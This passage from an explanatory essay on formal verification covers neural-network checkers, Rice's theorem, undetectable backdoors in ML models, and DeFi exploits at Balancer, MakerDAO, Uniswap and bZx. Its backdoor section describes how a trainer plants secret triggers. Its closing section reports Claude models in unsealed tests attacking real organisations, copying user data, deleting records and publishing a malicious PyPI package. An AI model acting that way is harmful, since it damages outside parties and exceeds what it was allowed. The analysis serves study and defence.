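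BEAVER proves a narrower kind of claim. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and the checker explores the most likely continuations and adds up their probabilities. Suppose that continuations known to be acceptable add up to 70%, and those known to leak private data add up to 10%. The remaining 20% are unexplored, so the true chance of a leak is between 10% and 30%. Further exploration narrows the range, and at every stage the range is proved to contain the true chance. But X now includes only the prompts that somebody tried, so the proof doesn't cover anything else a user might type.

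### Rice's theorem

People sometimes argue that no proof about an advanced AI system is possible even in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program ever pays money to a certain address. Suppose one could. For any program P that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then pays the address. The new program would pay only if P stopped, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every P, whether P stops.

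*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. The theorem does not rule out a proof for the particular model about to be released, which is the only one the developer needs to certify. It also applies to programs in general, yet engineers have proved properties of the deposit contract and many other programs. A checker for arbitrary models is also possible if it can sometimes answer "unknown".

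Rice's theorem does not rule out a complete checker for a plain ReLU network. The network stops after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of cases, so a checker with enough time can settle any property that linear inequalities can express. An agent that writes itself notes and runs its own programs with no time limit is closer to the programs Rice's theorem describes. Melo and colleagues similarly want developers to build guarantees into a system's design, including a guarantee that it always stops, rather than look for them afterwards.

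*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more pessimistic. It includes a result that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such properties when the possible inputs are unlimited. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, though proofs don't rely on observations. The paper also says that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

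### Undetectable backdoors

A second theoretical result is harder to dismiss. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate.

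Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the bank may have no practical way to detect the tampering. One of their constructions works on any model. Without the key, no efficient test that only feeds in inputs and looks at outputs can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee relies on the security of digital signatures, which blockchains also use to authorise payments. Their other constructions remain undetectable even if the bank can read every weight and all the training data, but they apply only to two simple kinds of learning, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. In these constructions, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

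A proof of robustness would still protect the bank, because a sound checker never certifies a network that has a backdoor, but the bank may be unable to get one. If an efficient checker certified honest networks and rejected those with backdoors, its answers would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So for some ways of training, a sound and efficient checker can certify almost none of the honest networks either. Certificates that sound checkers have already issued remain valid.

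Later papers disagree about how strong and general these backdoors are. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises one of the original constructions because an attacker without the key can do better than one who has it. It then offers a construction in which the key provably gives an enormous advantage, which strengthens the overall conclusion. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports extending the guarantee to modern image networks, including transformers. In one experiment, the backdoored network classified 93% of altered ship pictures as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean network. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) states the opposite view of backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting training data. Goldwasser and colleagues had already suspected that this method would leave detectable traces.

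All of this work assumes that the trainer may be dishonest. A developer who trains a model in-house therefore faces less risk than a customer who receives finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could supply the random numbers themselves and demand a proof that the trainer carried out the computation correctly. This works when the trainer provides only computing power, but much less well when the customer is also paying for expertise. Some further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor, since those based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the customer knows the rough size of the secret input changes that trigger it. The buyer of an agent with a fixed policy would have to arrange all such defences before release.

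### One output and a long run of actions

All the proofs described so far concern a single output. An ACAS Xu network gives new advice every second, and the aircraft's movements determine the network's next input. A typical proved rule is that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The network could obey this rule every time and still cause a collision, for instance by changing its advice halfway through the turn. Ruling out such collisions requires a proof about the closed loop, meaning the network and its surroundings as they act on each other.

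Bak and Tran tried to prove that the prototype prevents collisions. They made the task as easy as they could by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the advice is followed instantly and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier positions could have led to it. To check what the networks would have advised, they rounded the positions, speeds and directions to a grid and ran the networks on the grid points. If they could trace a collision back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, they had found one that the system should have prevented.

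The proof failed for the same networks that had been the field's showpiece since 2017. Tests with finer and finer grids found collisions that also happen in the original system, without any rounding. Safety could be guaranteed only for the rounded version, and only after narrowing the range of speeds at which the protected aircraft may fly.

Other methods work forwards. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to bound all the states the system could be in after one step, then use that region as the starting point for the next. Each region contains every state the system can reach, plus some it cannot, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the region 10% wider than necessary, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, observes that this limits how many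 steps such tools can handle. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that the number of quantities describing the state also matters. A grid with ten divisions per quantity has 100,000 cells for five quantities and 100 million for eight.

As with a contract, a guarantee without a time limit needs an invariant, which here is that the system stays within some set of safe states. *Vancomycert* cites earlier work that gave such a guarantee for aircraft. Researchers first proved that any controller staying within certain limits avoids collisions forever, then checked that a particular network stays within them. The 2026 competition had twelve questions about invariants for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights, in systems whose states consisted of two to six numbers. The winner proved six and refuted the other six.

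Such proofs also need a mathematical description of the surroundings, which for aircraft comes from physics. In another part of the competition, the proofs concerned a drone whose movements were approximated by a small neural network, so they apply to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Contracts are easier because the records a contract stores change only when its own code runs, and a prover can go through its functions one by one. A language model is in a loop even while it writes a single reply, since each word becomes part of the input for the next. When it acts as an agent, its inputs also include web pages, the results of its tools and messages from people who may be trying to mislead it, and nobody has equations for how those people will answer.

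## Proofs of a property that was not enough

The ACAS Xu networks had been proved to obey rules about single pieces of advice, yet Bak and Tran found collisions in simulation. Balancer, a token exchange run by smart contracts, had a similar failure. On 3 November 2025 a thief took more than $100 million from its pools, although Certora had proved two properties of such pools in 2022. Neither property concerned prices, so the thief didn't have to break either one.

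### How the thief emptied the pools

A Balancer pool is a shared stock of two or more tokens. People who deposit tokens receive pool tokens, which are shares in the stock. Traders swap one token for another at a price the contract calculates from the amounts in the pool. The thief attacked composable stable pools, which are meant for tokens that trade at a nearly constant rate. Many of these pools paired ether with tokens that represent ether deposited with validators. Those tokens are worth somewhat more than plain ether because they accumulate interest.

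Before calculating a price, the contract multiplies each amount by an exchange rate to put everything in the same units. It works in whole numbers of the smallest unit, which for ether is a billionth of a billionth of a coin, so it usually has to round the result. When a trader asks for a fixed amount and the contract works out the payment, it should round the amount up, so that any error costs the trader and not the pool. Balancer's contract rounded it down, so these traders paid for slightly less than they received.

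Balancer's developers knew about the rounding and wrote in a comment that they expected its impact to be minimal. They were right about ordinary trades, because rounding down discards less than one unit, which is a large share only of a tiny amount. Suppose the rate is 1.058, close to one that Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, found in the attack. If a trader asks for 1,000,001 units, rounding 1,058,001.058 down to 1,058,001 loses less than one part in ten million. If the trader asks for 17 units, rounding 17.986 down to 17 loses 5.5%.

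Seventeen units of ether were worth about six trillionths of a cent, so stealing 5.5% of them was worthwhile only because it lowered the price of pool tokens. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) explains that this price is roughly D, the contract's figure for the total value of the pool, divided by the number of pool tokens. Each underpaid swap left D a little lower than it should have been. The difference would not have mattered in a pool with thousands of coins, so the thief first had to take nearly all the coins out.

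Balancer's design made that possible without any money up front. Composable pools trade their own pool tokens alongside the others, and Balancer lets a trader string many swaps together and settle up only at the end. The thief could therefore "sell" pool tokens without having them, take out almost all the other coins, and owe the pool tokens until the end of the batch. With the pool nearly empty, dozens of tiny swaps pushed D down further and further. Pool tokens then cost almost nothing, and the thief bought enough of them to settle the debt. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* gives the amounts for one pool:

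| | Pool tokens | Interest-bearing ether (wstETH) | Plain ether (WETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief sells pool tokens on credit | −6,825.6 | +4,270.8 | +1,977.1 |
| Thief buys pool tokens back | +6,846.0 | −11.0 | −13.2 |
| Thief keeps | 20.4 | 4,259.8 | 1,963.8 |

The swaps ran inside a single transaction, so nobody could step in between the sale and the repurchase.

Published figures for the loss differ partly because they cover different exchanges. On the day of the theft, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported a security firm's estimate of about $128 million. CertiK later counted about $130 million, of which about $113 million came from Balancer itself and the rest from two exchanges that used copies of its code, Bex ($12.4 million) and Beets ($3.8 million). Balancer's post-mortem gave $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer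 recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Rekt's anonymous account, *Balancer*, traced only about $111 million and suggested that the larger totals might include thefts by copycats, the first of whom struck 53 minutes after the attack began.

Sources also disagree about how much the thieves kept. AMBCrypto subtracts $45.7 million that Balancer and others recovered or protected, which leaves $75.4 million. But $19.3 million of the subtracted money was apparently never stolen, because it was in newer pools that Balancer managed to pause. (Its power to pause the older ones had expired.) If that $19.3 million is not subtracted, the thieves kept about $95 million, close to CertiK's figure of $96.4 million. In March 2026 the company behind the exchange announced that it was closing, though the exchange was to continue (The Block, *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*, 2026).

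### What Certora had proved

Certora proved in 2022 that users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody can create new pool tokens unless the pool's assets increase correspondingly. Both properties are useful, and checking balances against total supply can expose errors such as the self-transfer bug in bZx.

The Balancer contract sold its existing pool tokens too cheaply, so the thief did not need to create coins or pool tokens from nothing. A property that covers only the number of tokens can hold even when the price is wrong.

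People can easily read more into a proof than it contains, even after a theft. The property Certora describes compares two counts of pool tokens and doesn't involve the pool's assets. But Rekt wrote that Certora had verified that the supply of pool tokens could never exceed the pool's total assets, which would be a much stronger guarantee.

After the theft, Certora named two properties that it believes would have exposed the flaw:

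- **Round trip:** swapping one token for another and then back never leaves the trader with more than at the start.
- **Share value:** no operation by a user lowers the value of a single pool token.

The share-value property applies directly to this attack. If D is 1,000 and there are 100 pool tokens, each is worth 10. A swap that lowers D to 990 without changing the number of pool tokens breaks the property. Because a prover checks an invariant one call at a time, it wouldn't need to find the whole sequence of swaps. A single underpaid swap in a nearly empty pool could be the counterexample.

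### Which auditors saw the flaw

The rounding function was harmless when Balancer's developers wrote it. It multiplied amounts only by powers of ten, which gives whole numbers, so there was nothing to round. The developers warned in a code comment that this would change if another contract replaced the multiplier. In July 2021 they added a type of pool that replaced it, using exchange rates such as 1.058. The table combines dates from Brener and colleagues with those in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, an account by Trail of Bits, another audit firm.

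| Date | Event | Flaw in the code under review? |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits the first stable pools | No |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits audits Balancer and finds similar rounding problems | No |
| 16 July 2021 | Developers add pools with exchange rates | The flaw enters the code |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits changes to the original stable pools | No, the affected pools were outside its scope |
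| 20 September 2021 | Developers add the pools that they later renamed composable stable pools | The flaw spreads to the type robbed in 2025 |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits audits a related type of pool | Yes, and it reports the rounding with "undetermined severity" |
| 2022 | Certora reviews stable pools and proves its two properties | Yes, but it misses the flaw |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits audits composable stable pools | Yes, but the mathematics library was outside its scope |

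Trail of Bits came closest to catching the flaw. In October 2021, its auditors could not tell whether anyone could profit from the rounding, and they recommended extensive random testing to check the rounding direction throughout the code. The firm now says that the thief used the same vulnerability. It rated the arithmetic of those pools "Moderate" at the time, and says it would now rate any code "Weak" if it lacked a thorough plan for rounding. Its explanation for missing the flaw in September 2022, that the mathematics library was out of scope, may be incomplete, because Brener and colleagues place the fault in the functions that scale amounts before the main calculation.

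All of these firms are writing about their own work. Brener and colleagues argue that clients should hire auditors continuously, and OpenZeppelin would benefit if they did. Certora was working for Balancer at the time of the theft, as Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, note. OpenZeppelin does identify the exact versions of the code it reviewed, so anyone can check its dates against the public record of changes.

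### Whether a better specification would have helped

Certora's two later properties give some support to the view that Balancer only needed a better specification. Neither property refers to rounding or depends on knowing how the attack worked, and an investor with no technical knowledge could have asked for both. Certora also says that it routinely proves such properties for other exchanges and lending services, so no one needed the theft to think of them.

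But choosing the right property might not have been enough in 2022. If Certora's simplified arithmetic left out the rounding error, the share-value property could have held in the model and failed on the blockchain. Balancer's third version has a simpler design, and Certora checked that its calculations round correctly, but parts of it were still too complex to prove from end to end. Certora therefore proved the round-trip property on a simplified pool and added tests. Certora acknowledges that this property does not rule out every attack.

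Experts also keep changing their minds about which properties are sufficient. The usual rule is that rounding must favour the exchange over the trader. Balancer broke this rule, and BlockSec still treats it as the standard. Trail of Bits now considers it insufficient, because code can follow it and still contain errors that appear only over several operations. The firm wants developers to write down every rounding invariant, justify each one, and then check them all with random tests.

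A much simpler defence might have worked as well as a proof. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, point out that Balancer's contract did not check how much D had changed. It could have compared the value of a pool token before and after each batch and cancelled any batch that lowered it. This check only compares two numbers, so it avoids the arithmetic that defeats solvers. Someone would still have had to think of it before deployment and decide how much harmless rounding to allow.

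A better specification would probably have helped, especially if the contract had enforced it. But Balancer's specification looked adequate to several teams of specialists for years, and the missing property became obvious only in 2025. The developers of an immutable contract have to identify such a property before release.

### MakerDAO's fake auctions and false equation

MakerDAO had a narrower escape in 2019. It issues Dai, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, which people borrow by locking up other tokens as collateral. That October, a month before the launch of a version that would accept several kinds of collateral, MakerDAO's *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (2019) announced that its core contracts had passed formal verification. It also disclosed that outsiders paid to find bugs had found three serious ones and a critical one.

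The critical bug involved auctions of collateral. If MakerDAO shut the system down, one contract would cancel the auctions in progress and refund the bidders in newly created Dai. An outside researcher, lucash-dev, reported in *Steal ALL collateral during liquidation by exploiting lack of validation in `flip.kick`* (2019) that anyone could open an auction and enter a bid that nobody had paid. During a shutdown, a thief could enter a bid as large as the entire supply of Dai, collect that amount as a refund, and exchange it for all the collateral. CoinDesk's *MakerDAO Bounty Program Catches 'Critical' Bug Before Launch* reported that more than 10% of the collateral was at risk and that the finder received $50,000. MakerDAO fixed the bug before the system held any money.

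The MakerDAO case is weaker evidence about proofs than the Balancer theft. MakerDAO had not yet finished verifying its less central contracts, so there may have been no proof covering the auctions. But a proof might not have helped. *When Invariants Aren't* (Barry and Kirstein) reports that MakerDAO's original verification dealt with one function at a time. If the specification for opening an auction says only that the contract records the bid it receives, the faulty code satisfies it. To rule out the theft, someone would have had to add the requirement that every recorded bid has been paid.

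Barry and Kirstein, who worked for MakerDAO and Certora respectively, describe a different surprise from 2022. MakerDAO's developers had a favourite invariant, which they called the Fundamental Equation of DAI:

total Dai = debt of all borrowers + debt that the system itself has to cover

MakerDAO's developers had known the Fundamental Equation of Dai since 2018 and believed it was mathematically provable. By May 2022, about $6.5 billion of Dai was in circulation. When the developers checked the equation with Certora's prover, it found a counterexample.

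The contract stores each loan as a base amount and multiplies it by a growing rate to add interest. At 5% a year, the rate after two years is 1.05² = 1.1025, so a base amount of 100 means a debt of 110.25 Dai. One function can set the rate back to zero, which removes 110.25 from both sides of the equation. Another function, meant for new types of collateral, changes a rate of zero to 1. If somebody then calls it, a debt of 100 reappears on the right-hand side, with no Dai to match it on the left.

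No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's voters and the contracts they trust can call these functions, and they could do worse damage in other ways. The episode is still a good argument for formal verification, because about four years of reviews and tests had failed to correct a false belief about a prominent system, and an attempt to prove it exposed the error.

Sometimes writing down the property is enough to reveal a bug. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* describes a pool contract in which the company's engineers found a rounding error while working out exactly what the contract should do, before they tried to prove anything. Nethermind sells this service and so has an interest in the claim, but the developers also found the gas problem in the deposit contract when they read the specification.

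### Exact rules and "do no harm"

Proofs are becoming easy to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to automate most of the work, since a proof checker will reject any invalid proof a language model writes. He thinks the hard part will become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. Baek had much the same experience with AI-written proofs.

Some rules for an AI agent are as easy to state as Certora's solvency properties. An agent that pays a household's bills, for example, might have a rule that it never spends more than $500 in a day. A program can decide from the list of payments whether the agent has obeyed. But an agent that obeys can still send $500 to a fraudster every day until the account is empty. It can also sign the owner up for an expensive two-year contract, or give the account password to a stranger. The developer can add a rule against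 each of these, but the agent could still cause harm that no rule on the list forbids.

"Do no harm" covers all these cases, but nobody can prove that an agent obeys it, because nobody can write down the set of harmless emails. The same message may seriously harm one reader and not another. Doing nothing can also cause harm, because failing to pay an insurance bill may cost the owner more than paying a fraudulent one. A developer can ask people or a language model to judge individual cases, or translate parts of the instruction into exact rules, but these are substitutes for "do no harm" and may differ from it in ways nobody has noticed.

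Balancer's developers, like those of the deposit contract, at least had an exact standard to meet. Balancer's pools followed a mathematical formula, so the requirement "never charge less than the exact formula would" has a clear meaning, even if it is hard to prove that the code meets it. An agent's developer can find such standards for small parts of the job, such as adding up an invoice, but not for deciding whether the owner would want to pay it.

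Meeting a stated aim can damage an unstated one, as it did when Anthropic added a sentence to Claude Code's instructions to shorten its answers. Anyone could have measured compliance by counting words, but Anthropic also wanted good code, which the sentence didn't mention. Anthropic could at least withdraw the sentence, which the developer of an agent with a fixed policy could not do.

### Buterin's overlapping specifications

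Buterin returned to the problem of intent in a post on X on 22 February 2026. Okoth (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users*, quotes him as saying that perfect security is impossible because a user's intent is "fundamentally an extremely complex object". His example is a user who wants to send 1 ether to Bob. The software identifies Bob only by a string of characters, which may belong to an impostor or to a thief who has stolen Bob's key. Shibu, in *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security*, notes that if the blockchain has split in two, people may also disagree about which coin is the real ether. Privacy is harder still, because encrypting a message hides its words but not who writes to whom and when, from which an observer may learn as much.

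In 2016 Buterin recommended proving narrow statements and adding other defences. He later proposed a common purpose for those defences, which is to have users express their intent several times in different ways and to let the system act only if all the versions agree. This is needed because anything a user can enter is too simple to express the whole intent. A programmer does this by writing both a program and the properties it must satisfy, and someone making a payment can do it by approving both the transaction and a preview of its result. Spending limits and extra confirmation for new addresses add information about what the user normally wants, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Redefines Crypto Security as User Intent Alignment*. Buterin would keep small everyday payments easy and save the extra steps for dangerous ones.

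Buterin would also let language models help determine what a user intends. They encode a good deal of common sense, and one trained on a particular user's habits might detect requests that are out of character. But he says they should "under no circumstances" be the only means of determining intent.

The Balancer case suggests that the versions must differ in substance. Certora's two proved properties overlapped, but both were about the number of pool tokens, so the second did little to protect their price. A check on share value would have addressed the price directly. Similarly, if a developer uses one language model to approve the actions of another, and both were trained on much the same text, a message that fools one may well fool the other. A spending limit is a cruder test of intent, but no message can get a larger payment past it.

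Requiring agreement also means that the system will sometimes refuse to do what its user wants. In the pool contract that Nethermind reviewed, a safeguard against reentrancy was so strict that certain inputs in a certain order locked a legitimate participant out of the pool. The developers learned of this in a review and could still correct it. If an agent that cannot be changed is released with an equally strict safeguard that nobody can override, the safeguard may keep both thieves and the owner from reaching the owner's money.

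## Sound parts that fail when they interact

Balancer lost money because of a fault in its own code, but a contract can also lose money through its interaction with another contract, even when its code does exactly what its developers intended. Any contract on a blockchain can call any other, so developers build lending services on top of exchanges they don't control. This is an example of composition, in which separately written programs run together and can call or influence one another.

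A proof about one contract has to make assumptions about others, including those that strangers will write years later. For example, it may assume that there is no reentrancy, which happens when another contract calls back into the first one before the first has finished running. In April 2020 a thief used such a callback to empty a pool on Uniswap, an exchange whose developers had commissioned proofs about its code.

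### The first Uniswap exchange

Uniswap's first version opened in November 2018, according to Zealynx's *Uniswap V1*. Each token has its own pool, which holds that token and ether, and no trade should lower the product of the two amounts. If a pool holds 10 ether and 10 tokens, the product is 100. When a customer sells it 10 more tokens, the pool has 20 tokens and must keep 5 ether, so it can pay out the other 5. A 0.3% fee makes the actual payment slightly smaller. Nobody can upgrade these contracts, as Uniswap confirms in its paper on the second version.

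Uniswap's *Pool Liquidity* mentions a formal model of this pricing rule and a "lightweight formal verification" of the code. Runtime Verification, which also verified the deposit contract, published the proofs. *Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2021), which reused the proofs, reports that they split the bytecode into its possible paths and give, for each path, the conditions under which a call succeeds and a formula for the result. One path belongs to the function that buys tokens from a customer and pays in ether.

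That function calculates the payment, sends the ether and only then collects the tokens. With an ordinary token, nothing can happen in between. But some tokens follow a standard called ERC-777, under which the token contract notifies the sender before it moves any tokens. If the sender is itself a contract, the notification runs that contract's code, which can start another sale. OpenZeppelin explained in 2019 how to profit from this. At that moment the pool has paid out ether but hasn't received the tokens, so it overprices the next sale. Here is what happens when someone sells 5 tokens twice, ignoring the fee:

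| | One sale after the other | Second sale inside the first |
|---|---|---|
| Pool at the start | 10 ether, 10 tokens | 10 ether, 10 tokens |
| First payment | 3.33 ether | 3.33 ether |
| Pool when it prices the second sale | 6.67 ether, 15 tokens | 6.67 ether, 10 tokens |
| Second payment | 1.67 ether | 2.22 ether |
| Pool at the end | 5 ether, 20 tokens | 4.44 ether, 20 tokens |
| Product at the end | 100 | 88.9 |

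Each of the two payments in the right-hand column is correct for the amounts in the pool when it is made, yet the product falls. Checking an invariant one call at a time works only if each call ends before the next begins, and the callback breaks that condition. More sales bring a larger profit. In OpenZeppelin's example, a pool starts with 30 ether and 5,000 tokens. Selling 7,000 tokens to the pool in 20 ordinary sales earns about 17.4 ether, while nesting the sales inside one another earns about 22.2.

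An audit by ConsenSys Diligence had already warned that with such a token "all the liquidity funds might be stolen", according to DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH*. The auditors had considered what sort of token somebody might bring to the exchange, and in this case that was more useful than the proofs. A post quoted by Bitcoinist dates the warning to 16 months before the theft, when the exchange had probably just opened, but by then nobody could repair the code. Uniswap's developers said they didn't support ERC-777 tokens, but their website didn't mention this, and anyone could open a pool for any token.

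On 18 April 2020, a thief emptied a Uniswap pool for imBTC, an ERC-777 token backed by bitcoin. DeFi Rate put the loss at about $300,000, while SiliconANGLE (2020) gave a range of $300,000 to $1.1 million. About 24 hours later, a similar attack with the same token hit the lending service Lendf.Me. *Uniswap and Lendf.me hacked, attacker stole $25 million worth of cryptocurrency* (Paganini, 2020) put the combined loss at more than $25 million, though the thief later returned the money from Lendf.Me.

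Tokenlon, the company behind imBTC, argued that the token standard had no known vulnerability and that only its combination with Uniswap or Lendf.Me made the thefts possible, according to *Hackers steal $25 million worth of cryptocurrency from Lendf.me platform*. This description is fair, because the callbacks have legitimate uses, such as stopping people from sending tokens to a contract that can never release them, and Uniswap's order of steps was harmless with the tokens its developers had in mind.

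### Flash loans and manipulated prices

Composition also let thieves fund attacks with flash loans, which require no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction either completes or has no effect, so if the borrower fails to repay, the loan is reversed too. The lender therefore faces no risk of default and can offer everything it holds to a stranger. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that in September 2020 the largest such lender, Aave, had more than $1 billion available at a fee of 0.09%.

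Their paper reconstructs a theft on 18 February 2020 from bZx, the lending service that a thief later robbed through the self-transfer bug. bZx lent ether to people who deposited other tokens as collateral, including sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar. bZx valued sUSD using the prices on two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. These exchanges served as its oracle, a service that supplies a contract with outside data such as prices.

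Before the theft, one ether bought about 268 sUSD. The thief bought so much sUSD on the two exchanges that one ether now bought only about 108, which made each sUSD look about two and a half times as valuable as before. The thief bought the rest elsewhere at close to the old price, and then borrowed against all of it:

| Step, all within one transaction | Ether in the thief's hands |
|---|---|
| Takes a flash loan of 7,500 ether | 7,500 |
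| Buys 1,099,841 sUSD for 4,417.86 ether | 3,082.14 |
| Deposits the sUSD with bZx and borrows 6,799.27 ether | 9,881.41 |
| Repays the flash loan | 2,381.41 |

The profit was about $635,000, and the transaction fee was $118.79. At the old price, the sUSD was worth about 4,100 ether, so bZx's lenders were short by about 2,700 ether.

A theft from bZx three days earlier had involved an ordinary programming mistake. The code contained a check that would have stopped the theft but didn't run it properly. On 18 February, bZx applied its usual rule that collateral must be worth one and a half times the loan. Uniswap also worked as designed, since a large purchase is supposed to raise the price. Priyadarshini and Bartoletti (2025), in *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions*, point out that the component an attacker manipulates in such a theft needn't be vulnerable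 itself. The mistake was to value sUSD at a price that anyone could move for a few seconds.

Qin and colleagues wrote a program that calculated the best amounts to borrow and trade in less than 13 milliseconds, and found that the thief could have made $1.1 million. Larger thefts followed. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven flash-loan attacks between October 2020 and April 2022, with losses of $24 million to $200 million each.

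Thieves still rob lending services through their oracles. On 3 December 2026, White reported in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that somebody had forged a price update to Hydration, a financial service with its own blockchain. The update appeared to come through Wormhole, which carries data between blockchains, and made a small amount of collateral seem worth billions of dollars. The thief borrowed against it and took about 1,421 ether without distorting any market price, whereas the bZx thief had to trade more than a million dollars' worth of tokens to distort one. Hydration then paused its entire network and offered the thief 10% of the money for returning the rest.

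### Proofs about several contracts at once

To rule out such thefts, a proof has to cover what an attacker can earn from all the contracts together. Babel and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this. They start from maximal extractable value, or MEV, which is the most an attacker could take by adding transactions and choosing the order in which the blockchain runs them. If S is the present state of the blockchain and C is a new contract, then C composes safely with S when

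MEV(S with C) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(S)

where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0, adding the contract must not increase the attacker's best possible haul at all.

Surprisingly few contracts are safe to combine. Two copies of the same exchange can be unsafe together if their prices differ, because a trader can buy from one and sell to the other. Whether a combination is safe can also change with the state of the blockchain. For example, a contract that takes bets on a Uniswap price is safe to combine with Uniswap only while an attacker can't get enough ether to move that price. Babel and colleagues also warn developers that a contract somebody else deploys much later can make their own unsafe.

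The tool looks for the most profitable order of a given set of transactions. There are t × (t − 1) × … × 1 ways to order t transactions, so nine transactions have 362,880 possible orders, ten have 3.6 million and fifteen have 1.3 trillion. The tool skips orders that are bound to give the same result, but it could still complete the search only for blocks with at most nine relevant transactions. For larger blocks, it tried 400,000 random orders, about 11% of the total for ten transactions and 1% for eleven.

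A random search of transaction orders can be good at finding thefts, but it cannot prove that no worse order exists. In more than 90% of the smaller cases, searching 1% of the orders uncovered about 70% of the extractable value. Even the complete searches cover only attacker transactions that follow templates the user supplies. However, Babel and colleagues found that blocks with ten or more relevant transactions were rare in their data, and they could build on existing proofs for Uniswap.

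In *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026) object to the definition. Suppose attackers can already take $1 million somewhere on the blockchain. A new contract also holds $1 million, but an attacker who takes it can no longer take the first $1 million. The most an attacker can take is still $1 million, so the new contract passes even though an attacker can empty it. The objection also covers the opposite error, in which a contract fails because it gives its tokens to anyone who asks, even though it interacts with no other contract.

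The paper therefore measures only the new contract's losses, once for an attacker who can call any contract and once for an attacker who can call only the new one. If the two figures are the same, the rest of the blockchain gives the attacker no extra way to harm the new contract. In the paper's example, the new contract pays 10 ether if the price of a token on an exchange reaches 2 ether. The exchange holds 600 ether and 600 tokens, so the price is 1. An attacker with about 300 ether can use it to buy 200 tokens, which leaves the exchange with 900 ether and 400 tokens and raises the price to 900/400 = 2.25. The attacker collects the 10 ether and sells the tokens back. An attacker who can call only the new contract cannot move the price and gets nothing.

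Priyadarshini and Bartoletti turn this comparison into a score:

interference = 1 − (loss if the attacker can call only the new contract) / (loss if the attacker can call any contract)

The betting contract scores 1 − 0/10 = 1, the maximum, and the contract that gives tokens away scores 0. A contract that holds no money also scores 0, however flawed it is, because the score is calculated for one state of the blockchain. A good score on the day of release may therefore mean little once people have made deposits.

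Bartoletti and colleagues avoid much of the rapid growth in analysis by proving that, under certain conditions, an analyst can ignore every contract that the new one doesn't rely on. They also proved that the betting contract is safe if its price comes from an oracle that no attacker can influence. A forged update, like the one at Hydration, violates that condition. Their model also excludes contracts that call each other, so it doesn't cover the callbacks that emptied the Uniswap pool. Priyadarshini and Bartoletti make a similar assumption but don't consider it a limitation, because developers can prevent reentrancy with well-known programming patterns. That works for new contracts, but Uniswap's developers could no longer add such a pattern to theirs.

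### Claude models in a test that was not sealed

An AI developer's tests also rest on assumptions about what the agent can reach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

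Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs by four models, each lasting 10 to 34 hours:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
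| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised its mistake and stopped |
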